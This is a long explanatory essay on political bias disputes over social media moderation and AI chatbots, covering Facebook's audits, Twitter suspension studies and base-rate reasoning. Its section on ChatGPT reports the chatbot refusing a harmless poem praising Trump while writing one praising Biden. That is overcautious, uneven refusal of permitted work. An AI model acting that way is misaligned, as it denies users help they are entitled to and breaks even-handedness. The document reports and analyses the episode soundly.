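# Political bias disputes on social media and their lessons for AI model neutrality

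## What political bias disputes are about, on platforms and in chatbots

For about a decade, politicians, campaigners and ordinary users have accused social media companies of favouring one political side. Most of the accusations concern content moderation, which covers decisions to remove, label, demote or leave up posts, and to suspend accounts. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies have faced much the same accusations about their models' answers. Since 2025, the US government has also been making political neutrality a condition for models that federal agencies buy.

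Many Americans suspect technology companies of political bias. In February 2024, 44% of American adults said major technology companies tend to support the views of liberals over conservatives, almost unchanged from 43% in 2018, while 15% said the reverse and 37% said the companies support both equally (Pew Research Center, 2024). *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) reported that most Americans think social media companies censor political viewpoints that the companies object to, and that this belief is growing among Democrats. People who call a platform biased may mean quite different things by it.

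### What platforms and AI developers control

A platform has three main tools. It can take a post down or suspend the account behind it. It can leave the post up and attach a label, such as a warning or a link to a fact-check. It can also use its ranking algorithm, which decides which posts a user sees and in what order, to show a post to millions of people or almost nobody. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of what people want platforms to do about misleading articles, takes its title from these options.

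In practice, one of these tools can trigger another. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Palestine, found that when Meta wrongly removed a post, the account could receive a "strike" that reduced how many people saw its posts. Meta did not notify users of that reduction. Users can document a removal with a screenshot, but they mostly have to guess whether they have been demoted, and much of the dispute over "shadow banning" (hiding an account's posts without telling its owner) comes from this.

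An AI developer shapes a model's answers through the training text, post-training and the system prompt. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up facts, grammar and the writers' biases. In post-training, the developer uses ratings and written principles to adjust the model's answers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model.

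A chatbot generates its answers from what it learned in training, and nobody writes them in advance. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) compared the process to training a dog more than to ordinary programming. At that time OpenAI gave its human reviewers guidelines, some as broad as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and the reviewers rated sample answers. The model then generalised from those ratings to unforeseen requests. A slant can therefore appear in the answers without anyone at the company asking for it, which makes blame harder to assign.

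The central difference between platforms and AI developers is that a platform mostly judges what other people say, while a developer's model writes the answer. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) similarly distinguishes moderation, which deals mainly with what users may post, from disputes over language models, which centre on information the company provides to the user. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

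### Three charges in one word

An accusation of political bias can refer to biased intent, unequal treatment or unequal outcomes. Intent is biased when a company or an employee deliberately treats one political side worse. Treatment is unequal when the company handles similar cases from two sides differently, whatever its motive. Outcomes are unequal when one side is penalised or favoured more in total, which can happen even when the company treats similar cases the same way.

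An invented example shows how equal treatment can produce unequal outcomes. Suppose a platform forbids posts that give a false date for an election, and that the Green and Blue parties each have 10,000 supporters on it. In one month, Green supporters publish 400 such posts and Blue supporters publish 100. Moderators find and remove 80% of each group's posts, which is 320 Green posts and 80 Blue posts. A Green politician can truthfully complain that the platform removed four times as many posts from her side. But the platform treated both sides equally, because a post with a false date had the same chance of removal whichever side published it. We can't infer anyone's motives from these figures.

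Suppose instead that the moderators remove 100 of the 400 Green posts and all 100 of the Blue ones. The totals are equal and look fair, but the platform has let three quarters of the Green violations stand and none of the Blue. Intent can vary separately from both the totals and how evenly moderators apply the rule. If, in the first version, an executive's email explained that the company chose this rule over several others it considered because Green supporters would break it most, the Greens would have a grievance even though every moderator applied the rule evenly.

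Each charge needs different evidence. An investigator can show an unequal outcome by counting. To show unequal treatment, the investigator also needs either the base rate, which is how common the behaviour was in each group before enforcement (400 and 100 in the example), or closely matched cases from both sides. This evidence includes posts the platform deleted, which outsiders can rarely see. Showing intent requires internal messages, instructions to staff or testimony, because statistics can make intent more or less plausible but seldom settle the question.

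Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, turned the first two of these tests into formulas. What they call independence requires that removal be equally likely on both sides:

Pr(removed | left) = Pr(removed | right)

Separation, their other criterion, requires this only among items that are alike in every respect that could justify removal. They write J for those respects:

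Pr(removed | left, J) = Pr(removed | right, J)

The researchers tested for unequal outcomes (a failure of independence) and unequal treatment (a failure of separation) in 84,068 comments under 258 political videos on YouTube. They counted a comment as moderated if it disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often, so independence failed. But those comments also contained more swearing, and the videos drew more dislikes. Once the researchers matched comments on features like these, along with the extremeness of the video and whether it contained misinformation, they found no significant difference in moderation rates between left and right.

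The study was careful, but it had two limits. It classified the politics of the video, not of the commenter, and it could not determine why any given comment disappeared. Better data would not remove a further difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide what goes into J. A false election date is an easy case because anyone can check it. But many of the contested rules concern hate speech and misinformation, and a critic who thinks a platform's definition of hate speech already takes a side will not be reassured that moderators applied it evenly. Quite a lot of the political argument is about J, even when people present it as being about enforcement.

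### The platform disputes since 2016

In 2016 conservatives accused Facebook of slanting Trending Topics, its list of popular news stories. The complaint reached Congress by June 2019, when Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to limit platforms' immunity from lawsuits over user posts in order to encourage politically neutral moderation. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* article about a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called the decision wrong. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube banned Donald Trump. They let him back between November 2022 and March 2023.

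ITIF's *The Facts Behind Allegations of Political Bias on Social Media* (2023), a survey of the evidence by a technology policy think tank, sets out the conservative case: every elected American official whom a platform had suspended or banned was a Republican, employees of Facebook and Twitter gave their political donations overwhelmingly to liberal candidates, and platforms restricted the Hunter Biden laptop story. The suspensions are evidence of an unequal outcome. The donations suggest a possible motive but don't show that anyone acted on it. The laptop decision is a single case, and testing it for bias would require comparing it with how platforms handled a similar story about a Republican.

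The opposing position is that the charge is untrue. *False Accusation* (2021), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this claim in its title. Critics replied that the report's funder, Craig Newmark, had donated to Biden's campaign. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, opened an inquiry into whether platforms restrict users because of their speech or affiliations. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collected fourteen replies from researchers. The researchers generally argued that where conservatives do face more moderation, it is because they share more material from untrustworthy sources. Daniel Kreiss of the University of North Carolina argued instead that companies remove whatever they think will drive customers away, and that politics has little to do with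 it.

Critics on the left mostly argue that platforms police hate speech and misinformation too weakly and that their algorithms rank right-wing pages above left-wing ones. They also accuse platforms of deliberate bias. ITIF recounts an allegation, which *Mother Jones* took from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Facebook engineers adjusted a 2017 change to the news feed so that it would hit left-leaning outlets harder.

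Other complaints do not follow the American party divide. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that platforms sometimes remove speech from marginalised groups in bulk while treating powerful accounts more gently, for example by adding warning labels. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it classed as censorship on Instagram and Facebook, from more than 60 countries, and concluded that Meta was systematically silencing support for Palestinians. The appeal mechanism had malfunctioned in over 300 of these cases. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the cases were not necessarily representative, so although they show that Meta made many mistakes, they cannot be used to estimate the error rate or compare it with the rate for other users.

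BSR had already examined this complaint for the events of May 2021, after the Oversight Board asked for an independent review. It found no evidence of intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias, which arises when neutral-looking policies affect some people differently. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, which is unequal treatment even if nobody planned it. Meta also forbade praise of groups on US terrorism lists. That rule applied to everyone, but it affected Palestinians most because one of the listed groups, Hamas, governed Gaza.

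BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Although BSR had access to Meta's internal records, it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules.

### From ChatGPT's poems to federal rules

The best-known dispute over a chatbot began in January 2023 with *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, an article by Nate Hochman in the conservative magazine National Review. Hochman gave ChatGPT pairs of opposing requests. It refused to write a story in which Trump beats Biden in 2020, on the ground that this had not happened. But it wrote a story celebrating Hillary Clinton as the first female president after she beats Trump, which had not happened either. It also refused to write about Biden being corrupt but wrote in detail about Trump being corrupt. Some of Hochman's other requests, such as one for a story about a vaccine's side effects, had no counterpart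 from the left, so they are weaker evidence of a double standard.

By the end of the month, users had found a cleaner comparison, which was to request a poem admiring Trump and one admiring Biden. On 31 January an editor at the media-ratings site AllSides tried both requests from a new account, and the site's *Biased AI?* reported that the chatbot refused to write the Trump poem but wrote the Biden one. The fact-checking site Snopes published the same result that day. A tweet showing a similar pair of responses drew 29 million views, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, called the matter "a serious concern".

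ChatGPT's refusals gave different reasons. The one AllSides received singled Trump out as one of the people it was inappropriate to glorify because they were associated with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". In the test described in Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, the reply disclaimed any political opinions and offered a poem "objectively" describing Trump's impact. This second reason is a general policy, which the Biden poem plainly broke. The inconsistency fits a tendency learned in training better than a fixed rule about Trump, although it does not exclude such a rule.

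Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* separated two allegations that critics had combined: that OpenAI employees had deliberately made ChatGPT refuse political subjects, and that the company had programmed the answers it did give to lean left. Semafor's sources denied that OpenAI had ever created a rule or any training to avoid Trump. One possible explanation was that human raters had marked down inflammatory answers, and the model had learned to avoid Trump because so much of the internet's writing about him is inflammatory. That explanation is a guess, and the denial came from the accused company's side. The repeated tests do establish unequal treatment on one kind of request, but not whether it was intentional, and a pair of poems cannot show how ChatGPT's answers leaned overall.

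OpenAI conceded part of the complaint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised more neutral default settings but said this was "harder than it sounds". On 16 February the company published part of its guidelines, which told reviewers not to favour any political group and described any biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features". The poem problem may not have lasted long. In *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, Thapa (2023) wrote on 3 February that it had already been fixed.

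Some conservatives accepted that chatbots would reflect values and disputed which ones. In the *USA Today* article *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, granted that perfect neutrality was impossible but argued that OpenAI had "overcorrected" towards the left. A second article in National Review (2023) objected that ChatGPT stated "Transgender women are women" as settled fact when 60% of Americans in a 2022 Pew poll said that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman. It called for a democratic discussion of which values to build in. It also listed replies its author had received, including that the screenshots were fake, that "reality has a liberal bias" and that the rejected views were hate speech. Vice argued that conservatives had come late to the subject and were worried about the wrong thing, since the well-documented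 bias in such systems was against minorities.

In July 2025 the dispute reached federal purchasing, when an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required the language models that agencies buy to follow two Unbiased AI Principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In 2026 agencies began to write neutrality requirements into contracts and proposed policy. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, alongside conservative worries, liberals have come to object to the closeness between technology executives and the Trump administration. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the order had led Democrats to fear that chatbots would start tilting to the right.

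It is uncertain how many people such a tilt would reach. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question's wording.

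## How platforms answered accusations from the right and the left

Most of the public record on how platforms respond to accusations of bias concerns Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021. The company has investigated itself, paid outsiders to review it, rewritten rules, and tried showing people less political content. By several accounts, it also treated the people who complained more leniently.

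### Trending Topics

Facebook's Trending Topics listed subjects that people were suddenly discussing. An algorithm picked them out, and contract workers called curators checked them, wrote short descriptions and approved them. On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by several anonymous former curators. One of them, a conservative, said colleagues had kept out stories that interested conservative readers. Gizmodo also reported that curators held back stories from conservative outlets until a mainstream organisation such as the BBC or the *New York Times* covered them. Other former curators denied suppressing anything deliberately, and Gizmodo found no sign that managers had ordered it.

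If colleagues buried stories because they disliked the politics, their intent was biased. Waiting for the BBC to cover a story requires no political motive, but it would still delay conservative stories if those tend to start in smaller outlets.

Senator John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook the next day demanding answers. The company spent two weeks interviewing reviewers and analysing their decisions. Stretch (2016), Facebook's general counsel, reported in *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics* that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates". Stretch added that most of the supposedly suppressed subjects had trended more than once, but that the company could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

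The approval rates are only partly reassuring, because one side's candidate topics may have been stronger to begin with and a team-wide average would hide a single biased curator. Facebook conceded more about sourcing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, the company admitted that its guidance before July 2015 may have excluded some popular topics because major news organisations had not covered them. That is close to what Gizmodo had reported. Thune accepted the reply but noted that Facebook had relied on human judgment more than it had previously acknowledged.

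Facebook retrained its reviewers and stopped using lists of news outlets to decide which topics were real or important. In August 2016 it automated most of the process. The company said in *Search FYI* that it had always wanted to automate Trending to offer it in more countries, but was doing so sooner because of the year's complaints. It said its staff would now "make fewer individual decisions about topics". Facebook laid off the editorial team on 26 August.

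That weekend Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton, according to *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016). The *Washington Post* then logged every story that trended on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. It found five stories that were plainly fake, including one from a satirical sports site, and three that were badly wrong. The results also ran in the Daily Herald as *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*.

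The new instructions explain much of this. Facebook had told the old editors to verify each topic independently, such as by checking other news sources. It told their replacements to accept any topic with at least three recent articles, from any source, or one recent article and five related posts. A popular hoax easily passes that test. Nobody had kept a comparable log while the editors were in charge, so we can't say how much worse Trending became. But Facebook had removed both the list of reputable outlets and the people who checked stories. Both had been safeguards against hoaxes as well as possible sources of bias.

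Facebook dropped Trending altogether in June 2018. Hardiman (2018) reported in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that Trending accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average. The main feed mattered far more to publishers, and the argument over bias had moved there by then.

### The Kyl and Murphy reviews

In May 2018 Facebook began two outside reviews. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator working at the law firm Covington & Burling, looked into complaints from conservatives. Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, led a civil rights audit with lawyers from Relman Colfax. Only Murphy's team examined how the company worked, although people often describe both reviews as audits.

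*Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019) is based on interviews with about 133 conservative politicians, organisations and individuals. Kyl's team gave more weight to complaints with documented examples and sorted what interviewees said into six areas: ranking, content rules, content enforcement, advertising rules, advertising enforcement, and the politics of Facebook's workforce. Some interviewees pointed to wrongly removed passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. Many believed that Facebook penalised conservative content more often than liberal content. Kyl did not test that belief, and the report contains no enforcement data.

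On the right, Senator Josh Hawley's office called the audit "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook’s Conservative Bias Audit* (2019) and demanded that Facebook give a trusted third party access to its algorithm and moderation protocols. On the left, MediaJustice objected in *Facebook Report on Anti-Conservative Bias Promotes False Narrative* that Kyl had offered no evidence of actual bias. Both were right about the method, because a company can learn from interviews what people are angry about and which rules to review, but not how often it treats them unfairly.

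In response to one complaint, Facebook narrowed its ban on "shocking" advertisements to images of visible pain, distress, blood or bruising. The ban had also covered images of medical tubes attached to a body, which led Facebook to reject anti-abortion advertisements showing babies born prematurely. The rule did not mention abortion and presumably wasn't written with it in mind, but it heavily affected one side of that debate. The company also renamed its library of political advertisements, because charities that may not take part in elections disliked the label "political", and it hired four more people to handle complaints from smaller organisations, according to Kyl, in *Why Conservatives Don't Trust Facebook*.

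On the day the report came out, Kyl told reporters that Facebook might never be able to satisfy its critics on the right (The Washington Times, 2019).

Murphy's audit lasted two years and covered elections, content moderation, advertising, algorithmic bias, privacy and hiring, though only for the main Facebook app in the United States. Her team interviewed more than 100 civil rights organisations. It also worked with Facebook staff and received internal information that Kyl's interviews could not supply. For example, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) describes a six-month trial in which moderators who specialised in a few kinds of violation made fewer wrongful removals.

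Much of the data came from Facebook, and the auditors could not use it to answer their main questions. The company reported that its software had found 89% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained, up from 65% a year earlier. That percentage excludes any hate speech Facebook failed to remove. Facebook also reported removing 4.7 million pieces of content connected to organised hate in the first three months of 2020, but the auditors could not tell whether this meant better detection or more hate. When moderators removed a post as hate speech, Facebook did not record which group the post had attacked, so it could not check the complaint that it protected Muslims, say, less well than Christians. The auditors asked it to start collecting this information.

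During the audit, Facebook widened its rules against voter suppression, removed a vague exception for humour from its hate speech rules and agreed to hire a vice-president for civil rights. But it refused to extend its ban on white nationalism to posts that promoted the ideology without using the name. Some of the reforms in Murphy's report, such as better appeals, also appear in Kyl's, so it is hard to attribute them to either review.

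The sharpest disagreement concerned politicians. In September 2019 Facebook confirmed that it exempted politicians from fact-checking and would usually treat their speech as newsworthy. The exemption applied to every party, but the auditors objected that it gave powerful people more freedom than others to mislead voters. In May 2020 Facebook left up posts by Donald Trump that called official mail-in voting materials illegal, and another that warned "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter labelled the looting post as glorifying violence, but Facebook considered it a warning about state action, which its rules allowed. Murphy's team urged removal but could not speak to the decision-makers until after the decision.

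Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them, according to WGBH's *Report Slams Facebook for Vexing and Heartbreaking Decisions on Political Speech* (2020). Rashad Robinson of Color of Change, a campaign group helping to lead an advertising boycott, complained in WHYY's *Facebook civil rights audit* about "recommendations that they end up not implementing". Facebook did appoint a head of civil rights in January 2021, and by that November the civil rights team had nine full-time employees, according to Meta (2021).

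### Reports that Facebook spared conservative pages

While Kyl was collecting complaints that Facebook mistreated conservatives, some Facebook employees thought the company was protecting them. In the best-known example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2020 that policy executives had worried in late 2017 that a plan to reduce political news in the news feed would hit right-wing sites such as the *Daily Wire* hardest. The *Journal* said engineers then reworked the plan so that left-leaning sites, including the magazine *Mother Jones*, were hit harder than originally intended, and Mark Zuckerberg approved it.

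A former Facebook employee gave a fuller account in Mother Jones' *The Facebook News Is Even Worse Than We Thought* (2020). The employee recalled hearing that "we can't do a ranking change that would hurt Breitbart", the right-wing news site. Staff then changed the code and returned with a presentation that showed less harm to conservative sites and more to progressive ones. The employee said Facebook had singled out *Mother Jones* "to balance the ledger".

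In a denial that Mother Jones printed in full in *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020), Facebook said it "did not make changes with the intent of impacting individual publishers" and that many teams had reviewed the updates to make sure the reasons were clear and consistent. This denial covers only individual publishers, so executives could still have weighed the effects on left and right as groups. If the former employee's account is accurate, Facebook treated publishers less equally so that the outcome would look more balanced.

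The cost to *Mother Jones* is harder to establish. Its editor, Clara Jeffery, estimated it at $400,000 to $600,000 a year, but that figure covers the algorithm changes as a whole. Salon's *Facebook under fire for boosting right-wing news sources and throttling progressive alternatives* (2020) noted earlier reports that the 2018 overhaul favoured posts from friends and family, so the magazine would probably have lost traffic under either version. Several of Kyl's interviewees believed that the January 2018 change had cut the reach of conservative news more than that of liberal news. These claims about who lost more conflict, and only Facebook had the figures to settle the question.

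Other reports describe similar caution about enforcement. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2020 that, after the 2016 election, Facebook's policy chief in Washington, Joel Kaplan, had resisted removing a whole set of pages that spread false news because the removals would disproportionately affect conservatives. In August 2020, NBC News reported, based on leaked internal discussions, that staff had cancelled misinformation penalties against conservative pages, including Breitbart's. Facebook answered that fact-checkers rated individual posts but the company decided how to punish repeat offenders. In a press report excerpted on Election Law Blog, current and former employees also said that fear of Trump had made Facebook more deferential to right-leaning users.

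These accounts come mostly from unhappy staff and leaked documents, and leakers choose what to release. Nobody outside the company has seen the full list of penalties it waived, which might include some for left-wing pages. But several news organisations, using different material, described executives asking how a decision would look to Republicans. The accusations probably changed at least some decisions, although the reports don't show which side did better overall.

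Facebook treated some users leniently because of their prominence, not only their party. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described cross-check, a programme that gave at least 5.8 million prominent users extra review before Facebook enforced its rules against them, and exempted some of them from those rules. Facebook said the programme existed to prevent mistakes on accounts where they would have serious consequences.

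### India, Israel and Palestine

Facebook faced the same suspicion of deference in India, its largest market by number of users. In August 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ankhi Das, the company's head of public policy there, had opposed applying its hate speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a politician from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Singh had said that Rohingya Muslim refugees should be shot. Das reportedly told staff that punishing BJP politicians would damage the company's business in India. Facebook acknowledged that she had raised the political consequences but said this was not the only factor, and that it enforced its rules without regard to party.

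The opposition Congress party demanded an investigation. On 1 September, the BJP's information technology minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, wrote to Zuckerberg with the opposite complaint, accusing Facebook of deleting pages that supported the right or reducing their reach before the 2019 election. Two days later Facebook banned Singh, and Das left the company in October. The Singh case is good evidence that Facebook took politics into account in a moderation decision. But the dispute produced no comparison with similar posts by opposition politicians, so it cannot show that Facebook favoured the BJP in general.

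In the United States, too, the better-supported complaints of wrongful removal often come from minorities. In *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, Macpherson (2025) reviewed eight years of studies for the advocacy group Public Knowledge. She found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more than their behaviour warrants, but substantial research on excessive removal of posts by people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and women. She suggests that automated systems often miss cultural context and linguistic cues.

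BSR traced some of Meta's errors in handling Arabic posts in May 2021 to their causes. Meta's systems may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Instagram also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, because a contractor had copied it from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. A user who posted about the mosque could therefore lose visibility even if no one at Meta had made a judgment about Palestinians.

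BSR published its review in September 2022 with 21 recommendations. Meta committed to ten, agreed to partly carry out four, promised to study six and declined one. It also began using software to detect hostile speech in Hebrew.

Human Rights Watch reviewed 1,050 cases in 2023 and concluded that Meta had not kept these promises. All but one of the cases concerned the suppression of peaceful support for Palestine, and the other concerned a post supporting Israel. That ratio is weak evidence of bias by itself, because Human Rights Watch had publicly asked people to send in cases and supporters of Palestine may have been more likely to hear the request. The details of the cases are more useful evidence, as they included removals under the same policy on dangerous organisations that BSR had criticised. Meta denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice and said it was enforcing its rules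 during a fast-moving and polarised conflict.

### Showing less politics

A platform that angers someone with every decision about political posts can try to show fewer of them. In January 2021, weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that users did not want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. The next month Facebook began testing a reduction in political content for a small share of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. Facebook estimated that such content made up only about 6% of what Americans saw. In August it said it was giving less weight to predictions of whether someone would comment on or share a political post, because these were poor guides to what people found valuable.

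A reduction of this kind applies to left and right alike, but it still affects some outlets more than others. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2023, citing internal documents, that an especially severe version had reduced views of content from large news organisations such as Fox News and CNN more than views of content from outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations to charities through Facebook fell. The company settled for a milder version.

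In February 2024 Meta extended the approach to Instagram and Threads, which would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user did not already follow unless the user changed a setting. Meta's description of political content included posts about "social topics", and hundreds of creators signed a letter objecting to the default. Their complaint exposed a weakness in the approach, which requires a company to decide what counts as political when the parties disagree about whether a post about gay marriage or the climate does. Such a rule also hurts newcomers trying to find an audience more than established politicians with millions of followers.

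In January 2025, as part of a wider policy change, Meta stopped reducing how much political content it showed users. It said it would rank political posts from accounts people followed much like any other post, and recommend more political content to users who appeared to want it. Meta presented the change as a response to its users.

### Whether voters noticed

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how likely it is that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable. The table gives the percentage who thought this very or somewhat likely, with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

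| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72% | 85% | 62% |
| 2020 | 73% | 90% | 59% |
| 2022 | 77% | 92% | 66% |
| 2024 | 83% | 93% | 74% |

There is no sign in these figures that concessions to conservatives persuaded them. Between 2018 and 2020, Facebook published the Kyl report, relaxed the advertising rule and, if press reports are right, cancelled penalties for conservative pages. Over the same period, the share of Republicans who believed platforms engaged in censorship rose by five points, which left little room for further increases. Among Democrats, the share dipped and then climbed by 15 points in four years, and by 2024 large majorities of both parties held this belief.

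A separate survey of Americans by the free-speech organisation FIRE (2024) and the polling firm Ipsos found similar distrust. In it, 64% did not trust social media companies to decide fairly what people may post, and the same share did not trust the government to do so. Yet 78% thought it important for companies to moderate without bias, and 71% wanted an appeal process. Facebook had been expanding its own appeal process since 2018.

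This doesn't prove that the concessions failed, because the surveys cannot show what people would have believed without them. Much else happened between the polls, including the Hunter Biden laptop dispute, the bans on Trump and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, which could easily have made Democrats more suspicious. Pew asked about social media sites in general, so anger at Twitter could have hidden an improvement in opinions of Facebook. Pew also let respondents decide what "censor" meant, so someone who approves of removing racist posts might truthfully answer that platforms censor views they object to.

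Most voters also probably had not heard of the concessions. Few people outside politics will have read the Kyl report, and Facebook had no reason to advertise any penalties it had waived. News of a concession may even have confirmed the original suspicion, since changing the rules after a complaint can look like an admission of guilt. These polls all predate Meta's reversal of January 2025, so they do not show whether a much more public concession worked any better. An experiment could separate some of these explanations, for instance by describing a rule change to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's.

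## Why the same rules can penalise one side more

People who believe that platforms punish their side unfairly usually point to a count of removed posts or accounts. The Green and Blue example showed that an evenly applied rule can produce lopsided totals when one side breaks it more often. Real moderators also punish some people who broke no rule. Because the totals include these mistakes, neutral enforcement and outright discrimination can produce the same numbers.

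### The base-rate problem

Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 users each. In A, 400 users share links to low-quality news sites, and in B, 100 do. The platform suspends 5% of the users who share such links and, by mistake, 0.5% of those who don't. On average, A loses 23 users (20 sharers and 3 others) and B loses 9.5 (5 sharers and 4.5 others). A user in A is therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be suspended, although the platform ignored users' groups.

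Now suppose both groups behave identically, with 100 sharers each, but the moderators dislike A. They suspend 18.5% of A's sharers and 5% of B's, and make mistakes at the same rate as before.

| Case | Group | Sharers | Sharers suspended | Others suspended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule | A | 400 | 20 (5%) | 3 | 23 |
| Neutral rule | B | 100 | 5 (5%) | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Discrimination | A | 100 | 18.5 (18.5%) | 4.5 | 23 |
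| Discrimination | B | 100 | 5 (5%) | 4.5 | 9.5 |

We can tell the two platforms apart by comparing suspension rates among users who behaved alike, but not by the ratio of 2.4, because the totals match. Under the neutral rule, sharers in both groups face the same 5% risk of suspension, while under discrimination a sharer in A faces nearly four times the risk of a sharer in B. This is the separation test that Jiang and colleagues applied to YouTube comments.

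Mistakes also shrink the ratio. With no mistakes, the neutral platform would suspend 20 users from A and 5 from B, a ratio of 4. Most of B's users have done nothing wrong, so more of the mistaken suspensions fall on B. A penalty gap smaller than the gap in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a platform went easy on the worse-behaved side. A rule that punishes only repeat offenders can instead widen the gap if the heaviest sharers are concentrated in one group.

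### Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election

The best-known study of this problem, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh et al., *Nature*, 2024), sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the US election in October 2020. Half had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 at least once, and half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, so users in the Trump group were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended.

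The researchers then examined the news links that these users had shared in the month before the election. They chose 60 news sites, the 20 most shared from each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that a panel of 970 ordinary Republicans and Democrats, balanced by party, also rated the sites. On the panel's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. The Trump group also shared far more such links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

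Those differences could produce a large gap in suspensions even if Twitter ignored politics. David Rand, one of the five, explained in the replies Jackson collected that the team had simulated entirely politically neutral enforcement policies. These policies still suspended Trump-hashtag users at much higher rates because of what those users had shared.

The team found a similar pattern in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries. In one survey experiment across 16 countries, conservatives said they would share more claims about COVID-19 that were plainly false than liberals did. Twitter data on politicians and other political elites in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom showed conservatives linking to lower-quality news sites. The survey experiments are useful because platform moderators could not have affected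 the answers. Their weakness is that researchers choose the headlines and participants only say what they would share.

The study shows that the 4.4 ratio alone is not evidence of bias, but Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis cannot rule out bias. The researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended any particular account. They used links to low-quality sites as a stand-in for rule-breaking, but Twitter could also suspend people for harassment, spam or running fake accounts, and the two groups may have differed in those behaviours too. Political allegiance and link-sharing were also so closely connected that the researchers could not separate their effects on suspensions.

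On 8 January 2021, midway through the study period and two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts with ties to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*). Some of the suspended users in the Trump group may well have lost their accounts that day, for reasons only loosely related to the news sites they linked to. A critic could reasonably ask whether Twitter would have acted as sweepingly against a comparable movement on the left, and a study of link quality can't settle that.

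The sample is also limited, because people who post election hashtags are not typical voters and the results describe one period. Conservatives may have shared more low-quality news because they saw more of it, perhaps from their own politicians, rather than because of their psychology. The cause hardly matters to the question of bias, since a neutral rule would penalise them more either way.

### Who decides what counts as misinformation

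A conservative reader may accept the arithmetic and still object to the word "low-quality". Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University point out in Jackson that a study that relies on fact-checkers' classifications will miss any bias in them. Also in Jackson, Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a 2023 Harvard survey as showing that 90% of misinformation experts lean left. The experts' politics are a good reason to check their ratings against someone else's, though they don't make the ratings wrong.

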